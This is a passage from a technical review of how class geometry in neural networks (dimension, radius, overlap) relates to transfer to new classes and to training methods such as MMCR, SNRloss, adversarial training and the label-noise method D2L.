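The results depended heavily on the kind of new class. In the ten pairs of convolutional networks where the rule favored the less accurate weights, those weights always did better on flowers, cars and aircraft. For ResNet-152, moving to the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 82.3% but lowered probe accuracy on aircraft from 35.5% to 23.2%. On pets, the less accurate weights did better in only two of the ten pairs. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so training on it forces a network to keep the features that distinguish breeds, but puts much less pressure on it to keep those that distinguish airliners.

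The disadvantage can also disappear with more training. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers or cars, instead of training only a probe, both versions ended at about the same accuracy, though the version with higher-dimensional classes sometimes learned faster at the start.

### The failures on large vision transformers

The rule failed on the two largest vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. It was right on only one of nine datasets for ViT-H/14 and four of nine for ViT-L/16, compared with seven of nine for the smaller ViT-B/16. Without the three transformers, its success rate would be 80 of 99, or 81%.

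These pairs differ from the rest in how their weights were trained. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) describes SWAG, a method that trains networks to predict the hashtags that accompany images. According to PyTorch's *vit_h_14* documentation, both versions start from the same SWAG weights. One keeps them frozen and adds a linear ImageNet classifier, while the other fine-tunes all of them on ImageNet.

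The frozen version learned its features from hashtags, without ImageNet classes. This comparison therefore tests the effect of adding ImageNet training, whereas the convolutional pairs compare two ways of training on ImageNet. Fine-tuning compressed the ImageNet classes. In ViT-L/16, their effective dimension fell from 9.56 to 6.49, the largest drop in the table. But probe accuracy rose from 58% to 66% on wild species and from 45% to 56% on aircraft. Further training can evidently bring out features that help with new classes even as it compresses the classes it trains on.

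Image size complicates the comparison. The fine-tuned ViT-H/14 takes images 518 pixels on a side, and PyTorch's *vit_b_16* documentation gives 384 for the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, while the frozen versions of ViT-H/14 use 224. Chou and colleagues describe resizing all images to 224 pixels, which would put the fine-tuned versions at a disadvantage. This can't explain why the two largest fine-tuned versions did better, but it may have contributed to the rule's success on ViT-B/16.

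### Corrupted images and untrained networks

Chou and colleagues report two limits to the relation, the first of which concerns new images of classes the network was trained on. When they added noise, fog, blockiness or other corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images, though not for every corruption. The network's original readout still applies to these images, so training has kept the features it needs.

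The second limit is that transfer doesn't always improve as dimension increases. Untrained networks have classes of very high dimension but transfer badly, because the class centers are close together relative to the variation within each class. High dimension is of little use until training separates the classes. In the signal-to-noise formula without overlap, a signal of 0.05 and a dimension of 100 give a one-shot error of 40%, compared with 7% for a signal of 0.5 and a dimension of 35.

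Transfer can therefore improve as dimension falls early in training, and can worsen as dimension falls later. The sweep covers only the later part, because it includes only networks that already classify their old classes well. It does not give the dimension at which transfer peaks.

### Dimension across all images

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, also found that layers with higher dimension classified images from new classes substantially better. They examined 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, some trained with labels, some without, and some not trained at all. Their measure, which they call effective dimensionality, doesn't involve anchor points. They computed it from the covariance eigenvalues of 10,000 ImageNet images together, without separating the classes. To test transfer, they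 trained prototype classifiers on 50 new classes with 50 images each.

High dimension reduces noise in few-shot learning, but averaging 50 examples per class already removes most of that noise, so something else probably explains much of the benefit of high dimension in that case. Elmoznino and Bonner measured how far the images of each new class spread along the lines joining its center to the other centers. When they compared the same layer of the same architecture, this spread was smaller relative to the class's radius if the layer had a higher dimension. So less of the variation within a class pointed toward other classes, which helps even with many examples.

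Dimension across all images was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones, while Chou and colleagues describe the reverse for dimension within classes. These results are compatible because the two kinds of dimension can change in opposite directions. However, "high dimension helps transfer" can refer to a finding about either kind, and untrained networks are an exception only to the within-class finding. Elmoznino and Bonner also warn against comparing dimension across very different architectures, since normalization and other design choices can change it without changing what a network has learned.

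In the poster *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex*, Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell (2024) examined classes separately in 492 networks. The networks that best predicted activity in the human visual cortex had classes that were high-dimensional but well separated. This result fits the idea that a good general representation needs both properties, although predicting brain activity is a different task from learning new classes.

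### Where in the network transfer gets worse

Comparing layers within one network shows more directly than comparing networks that training can remove features that an earlier layer had. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and attached a linear probe to every layer. By layer 7 of 19, a probe for the CIFAR-10 classes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but shrank each class, moved the class centers apart and reduced the numerical rank of the activations across all classes to about the number of classes.

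Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of their networks, the probes worked best just before the tunnel and got worse inside it, closely following the fall in rank. Tunnel layers receive only the previous layer's output, so the useful features must have been present before the tunnel. In fully connected networks, extra depth only made the tunnel longer.

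Compressed classes transfer worse to new ones in some deep networks but not all. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and compared the penultimate layer's accuracy on new classes with the best layer's. The penultimate layer retained less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy in 39 networks and at least 95% in four. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. An 11-layer VGG variant retained 89%, while a 17-layer one retained 69%.

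Among eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. This is consistent with the results for PyTorch's weights. Without a tunnel, a network's penultimate layer is about as good for new classes as any of its other layers, but another set of weights may still have a better penultimate layer.

### When collapse carries over to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that neural collapse, the shrinking of each training class toward a point, explains why a network can learn new classes from few examples. They first prove that if the training images of two classes are tightly clustered relative to the distance between their centers, and there are enough of these images, further images of those classes will be tightly clustered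 too. They then prove that if the new classes are drawn at random from the same population as the old ones, and there are many old classes, the new classes will also form tight clusters, so a few examples are enough to locate each one.

The second step depends on both conditions. CIFAR-10's ten classes are a very small sample of the classes one might want to recognize, and aircraft models are not a random draw from the population ImageNet's classes came from. Even when both conditions hold, the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that a single anomalous pair of new classes can make one version of the bound meaningless.

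The two results also concern different classes. Tight clusters of *new* classes always help a few-shot classifier, as the signal-to-noise ratio implies, but Chou and colleagues measured the *old* classes. Compressing the old classes is harmless or even helpful if the new ones become equally compact and stay apart, but harmful if the new ones overlap.

The number of old classes matters because it can limit the dimensions available for separating new ones. If ten classes collapse to points, their centers span at most nine directions. Suppose the activations for new images also lie in those nine directions. By Cover's count, a hyperplane with an offset can then separate most random dichotomies of only about 20 new classes, even if each new class is a single point. A thousand collapsed classes leave up to 999 directions, enough for about 2,000 new classes. A probe that only has to name the class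 doesn't need every dichotomy, so it can handle more classes, but its task is also harder in nine dimensions than in 999.

### What the evidence says about the cause

Poor transfer has three main explanations: training discards features that aren't needed to separate the old classes, the network relies on shortcuts, or it saw too few classes. More than one can be true, since a network trained on few classes can discard more features and still separate them.

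The number of classes affects the tunnel. Harun and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes, and more classes greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, varying the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had a relatively small effect. Masarczyk and colleagues found that a VGG-19 developed tunnels of equal length on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has ten classes but several times as many images. In a ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100.

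The training settings must also affect which features survive, so too few classes can't be the whole explanation. Transfer differed widely among the networks in the CIFAR-10 sweep, which all trained on the same ten classes, and between the two versions of each convolutional network in the PyTorch test, which both trained on the same thousand.

Chou and colleagues favor an explanation based on shortcuts. A network might recognize cows partly by the grass around them, and then fail on a cow on a beach. The researchers interpret low effective dimension and low utility as signs that a network relies on a few features and uses them inefficiently. None of their experiments tests this directly. A network that relies on shortcuts should fail on old classes in unusual settings, not only on new classes. The tests on corrupted images come closest, and there the geometry was not the best predictor. But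 noise and fog don't remove the link between cows and grass, so the result doesn't rule out shortcuts.

The explanation that late layers discard features has the most direct support, because in networks with a tunnel a probe on an earlier layer does better on new classes than a probe on a later one. The difference between pets and aircraft also suggests this. But the late layers may only scale features down. Suppose a class varies equally in four directions, and a layer reduces the variance in three of them to a hundredth. The participation ratio falls from 4 to 1.06, but no information is lost, since a linear classifier can undo the change with weights ten times as large in those three directions. A probe with a limit on its weights, or with little training, may not do so. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before training the probe would help distinguish the two possibilities. If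 transfer recovered, the features had only been scaled down.

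## Training methods that change class geometry

Most of the evidence so far compares networks, layers or classes whose geometry differs for reasons nobody controlled. A network with compact classes may classify well because they are compact, or good training may produce both the compactness and the accuracy. Researchers have to change the geometry deliberately to distinguish between these explanations.

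One way to change class geometry is to edit the activation vectors of a trained network. Cohen and colleagues enlarged the class clouds, which changed only their radius, and Avidan and colleagues rotated them, which changed only the direction of their variation. Each experiment therefore shows that the property it changed affects classification. But such edits can't improve a working classifier, because rotating a new image's activation vector along with its class requires already knowing the class.

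The other way is to train a network toward a chosen geometry. None of the methods below changes radius, dimension or overlap alone, so they are better evidence about whether a geometric goal helps training than about which property matters.

### Maximum manifold capacity representations

Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*, made capacity into a training goal. Their method, MMCR, is self-supervised, meaning that it learns from images without class labels. Computing capacity from anchor points is too slow for this purpose, so they treat each cloud as an ellipsoid with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ along axis $i$ and define

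$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad R\sqrt D=\sum_i\sigma_i.$$

For small balls, $R\sqrt D$ determines capacity. The formula for $D$ here uses standard deviations where the participation ratio uses variances. For variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1, $D$ is 2.9 and the participation ratio is 1.6.

The sum of a matrix's singular values is its nuclear norm, which a computer can differentiate. Training then works as follows:

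1. Take a batch of images and make several random variants, or views, of each, for example by cropping and flipping it. The views of one image form a small manifold.
2. Pass every view through a ResNet-50 and a small extra network, and scale each output vector to length 1.
3. Average the outputs for each image to get its center.
4. Put the centers in the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{M}$, and adjust the weights to lower the loss

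$$\mathcal L=-\|\mathbf{M}\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm.

The loss depends only on the centers, but lowering it also shrinks the manifolds. The views are unit vectors, so the more their directions differ, the shorter their average is. If $R$ is the root-mean-square distance of the views from their center $\mathbf{c}$, then $\|\mathbf{c}\|^2=1-R^2$. For example, two views with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a center of length 0.87.

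For two images whose centers are at an angle $\theta$, the nuclear norm satisfies

$$\|\mathbf{M}\|_*^2=\|\mathbf{c}_1\|^2+\|\mathbf{c}_2\|^2+2\,\|\mathbf{c}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{c}_2\|\sin\theta.$$

Two perpendicular centers of length 0.87 have a nuclear norm of 1.73, as do two centers of length 1 that are 30 degrees apart. The norm reaches 2, the maximum for two images, when the views of each image are identical and the centers are perpendicular. With a single view per image, every center already has length 1, so nothing pulls views together. Yerxa and colleagues found that the network learned no useful representation in this case.

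They describe the loss as covering radius, dimension and center correlation in one term. But for a given center, the loss is the same whether the views vary along one direction or many, so it doesn't directly reward low dimension. They also tried a second term that penalizes the nuclear norm of each image's cloud of views, which does favor low dimension. Changing the weight of this term made little difference to how compressed the clouds became, and it changed accuracy on four datasets by about one percentage point at most.

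### How well MMCR works

The table gives accuracies for networks, all ResNet-50s, after 100 passes through ImageNet. The first and last columns are for linear probes, and the middle column is for networks fine-tuned on 1% of the ImageNet labels.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, 1% of labels | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCR, 8 views | 72.1% | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| MMCR, 2 views | 69.5% | 46.6% | 90.0% |
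| SwAV | 72.1% | 49.8% | 89.3% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 49.8% | 84.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 68.7% | 45.1% | 86.2% |
| SimCLR | 66.5% | 42.6% | 84.0% |

With two views, MMCR was about as accurate on ImageNet as the better alternatives. Part of that accuracy came from a slowly updated copy of the network whose outputs also went into the centers; without the copy, accuracy was 68.4%. Most of MMCR's lead came from using more views, which adds little computation to the loss itself because the size of that computation depends only on the number of centers.

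MMCR's lead also depended on short training. After 1,000 epochs with two views, it reached 73.0% accuracy, behind Barlow Twins (73.2%), BYOL (74.3%) and the best method listed (77.1%), although Yerxa and colleagues did not tune MMCR for the longer run. By 2023 standards, an objective derived from capacity worked about as well as objectives derived in other ways.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10, MMCR gave higher capacity than Barlow Twins or SimCLR. Its manifolds had a lower dimension but a larger radius, even though minimizing its loss would seem to shrink the radius. These differences appeared only in the last layers, both for views of one image and for whole classes. Yerxa and colleagues say they don't understand why MMCR produces this geometry. One possible factor is that they measured the output of the ResNet, while the loss applies to the output of the extra network after it.

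Compressing the views of single images separates classes even though the network never receives class labels. Yerxa and colleagues suggest that this happens because images of one class need similar compression. When they computed weight updates from single-class batches, updates from the same class pointed in more similar directions than updates from different classes. Even in the raw pixels, view manifolds were slightly more alike for images of the same class than for images of different classes. These results support the explanation but don't test it, because the researchers observed the updates without altering them.

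Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards an Improved Understanding and Utilization of Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* that the MMCR loss is lowest when all views of an image coincide and the images' centers spread evenly over the sphere. They also connected this optimum to the mutual information between views, which measures how much one view tells us about another. Many self-supervised methods have much the same objective, so MMCR's accuracy is weak evidence for capacity theory in particular.

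For $B$ images and $d$ output features, the nuclear norm can't exceed $\sqrt{B\min(B,d)}$. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training fell furthest short of the optimum when $B$ equaled $d$. Similarly, randomly placed centers reach only 85% of the bound when $B=d$ and both are large, but about 99% when there are ten times as many images as features. Batch size and feature count therefore affect how evenly the centers spread, independently of what the network learns about images. In tests on images paired with text, MMCR had mixed results compared with CLIP.

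Other methods add a manifold capacity term to an existing loss. *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024), which studies features for game-playing and control systems, reports that this term improved some self-supervised methods but made no significant difference to another.

### Training on the signal-to-noise ratio

Shang and colleagues put the formula for few-shot error into the loss itself. They used the Scattering Compositional Learner, the most accurate of their four networks for abstract rules. Each training batch held 16 rows of panels for each of 32 rules. Their SNRloss estimates the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of every ordered pair of rules $(a,b)$ and adds up

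$$\ell=\sum_{(a,b)}e^{-\mathrm{SNR}_a}.$$

Training can lower this sum by raising the signal or the dimension, or by reducing the overlap. Evening out the radii can also lower it, because the sum includes both directions of each pair. An SNR of 2 in both directions contributes a total of 0.27, while SNRs of 1 and 3 contribute 0.42. Hard pairs dominate the sum, since a pair with an SNR of 1 contributes about 20 times as much as a pair with an SNR of 4.

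Shang and colleagues compared SNRloss with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, on the same 15 splits into 35 training rules and five unseen ones. On the unseen rules, SNRloss gave higher dimension and lower overlap, and the signal stayed relatively high. But its error on those rules, 16.2%, was not significantly different from the error with cross-entropy ($p=0.26$).

SNRloss did beat prototypical loss, which had an error of 22.7%. Prototypical loss pulls each example toward the average of its class and away from other averages. It also produced high-dimensional rules, but with the lowest signal of the three losses, so high dimension alone was not enough. This comparison is the closest the study comes to separating the effects of the terms, though the two losses differ in other ways.

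After training with SNRloss, the SNR formula still predicted the errors for individual pairs of rules. If the average error really stayed the same while dimension rose and overlap fell, another term in the formula must have gotten worse, most likely the signal. The standard error across the 15 splits was 1.8 percentage points, so a modest improvement is also possible.

A larger obstacle is that the loss acts only on training rules. The average SNR for these rules reached 9.7 on new rows, which corresponds to almost no errors, but the 16.2% error on unseen rules corresponds to an SNR of only about 1. Once familiar classes are easy to distinguish, improving their geometry further need not improve the geometry of new ones.

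Small batches also limit how much the loss can reward high dimension. With 16 rows per rule, the usual estimate of the participation ratio can't exceed 15. True dimensions of 50 and 100 would give estimates of about 11 and 13, so the loss would hardly differ between them.

### Adversarial training and noise

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for people to notice, chosen to make a network misclassify that input. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) measured the cloud of activation vectors produced by 50 perturbed versions of an image, for each of 100 ImageNet images. Its main measure is width, $R\sqrt D$, which combines the effective radius $R$ and dimension $D$, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

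One study compared a standard ResNet-50 with two more robust kinds of network. The first was adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on perturbed images. The second, VOneResNet-50, replaces the first layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex that adds random noise to its responses.

Adversarial training kept the clouds at about the same width from layer to layer, while they widened in the standard and noisy networks. The noisy network still resists small perturbations better than the standard one, so robustness does not require narrow clouds.

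Noise seems to protect the network in a different way. It spreads the activations for each unperturbed image into a cloud too, and a small perturbation leaves the activations inside that cloud. To test this, Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell perturbed images from unperturbed ones by their activations. In the noisy layer, the classifier did poorly for weak perturbations and better for strong ones, as expected.

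Adversarial perturbations widened the class manifolds most in the standard network, less in the noisy networks and least in the adversarially trained one. Capacity in the last layer before the readout tracked accuracy across networks and attack strengths. The manifolds' centers also became more correlated as attacks grew stronger, so the greater width can't fully explain the lower accuracy.

Dapello and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in a smaller network for CIFAR-10. More noise made class manifolds wider, reduced capacity and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. It also increased the overlap between perturbed and unperturbed versions of an image. Because of these two effects, accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level. Varying the noise does not isolate one geometric property, because noise can raise both the radius and the dimension of a class.

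Noise can also change what a network learns. Dapello and colleagues trained a speech network with added noise, then switched the noise off for testing. The network was still more robust than one trained without noise, and its clouds of perturbed inputs resembled those of an adversarially trained network.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021), it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0% to 41.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.5% to 74.0%. Keeping the cloud around each image narrow evidently doesn't guarantee that the classes are easy to tell apart.

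### Rising dimension as a warning of wrong labels

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, used dimension to decide when to stop trusting the training labels. They estimated local intrinsic dimension in the second-to-last layer during training. With correct labels, the estimate fell as test accuracy rose. With 40% of labels wrong, the estimate fell and then rose, while test accuracy did the opposite. They suggest that a mislabeled image moves toward the class of its wrong label, where it is an outlier and raises the dimension around it.

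Their method, D2L, watches for an estimate more than two standard deviations above the average of recent passes through the data. It then returns the network to its state one pass earlier and replaces each label $\mathbf{y}$ with a mixture of that label and the network's own prediction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$:

$$\mathbf{y}^*=\alpha\,\mathbf{y}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{\mathbf{y}},\qquad \alpha=\exp\!\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}}\right).$$

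Here $i$ is the current pass, $T$ is the total number of passes, $d_i$ is the current estimate and $d_{\min}$ is the lowest earlier estimate. A rising dimension lowers $\alpha$, which shifts weight from the labels to the predictions.

The gains over cross-entropy were large when many labels were wrong. Forward, the strongest alternative in these tests, adjusts the network's predictions to account for how often one label replaces another.

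| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Forward | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 45.5% | 82.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN, 60% | 38.5% | 62.6% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 73.5% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

The estimate may be a poor measure of the dimension of individual classes. Ma and colleagues computed it from 20 neighbors within random batches of 128 images. With ten classes, an image has only about 12 others of its own class in the batch, so some of its 20 neighbors usually belong to other classes. If 12 neighbors are at distance 1 and eight, from other classes, are at distance 10, the estimated dimension is 0.7. If those eight are at distance 2 instead, the estimate rises to 2.4, although the class itself hasn't changed. The rise during training could therefore come from classes becoming less separated.

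This also helps explain an apparent conflict with Stephenson and colleagues, who found that images sharing a random label formed smaller, lower-dimensional clouds as a network memorized them. They measured each label's cloud separately, while Ma and colleagues measured neighborhoods that mixed classes. A rise in dimension isn't a sure sign of overfitting, because Ansuini and colleagues saw one in a network that did not overfit substantially. *CoLafier* (2024), a later method for handling wrong labels, still uses local intrinsic dimension as a guide.

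D2L's accuracy doesn't show that responding to dimension helped, because the factor $i/T$ lowers $\alpha$ over time even if the dimension never rises. If the dimension stays at its minimum, $\alpha$ falls from 0.61 halfway through training to 0.37 at the end, the same value that doubling the dimension would produce at the halfway point. Ma and colleagues compared D2L with other label-correction methods. Running D2L again with $d_i/d_{\min}$ fixed at 1 after the turning point would show how much the later dimension estimates add.
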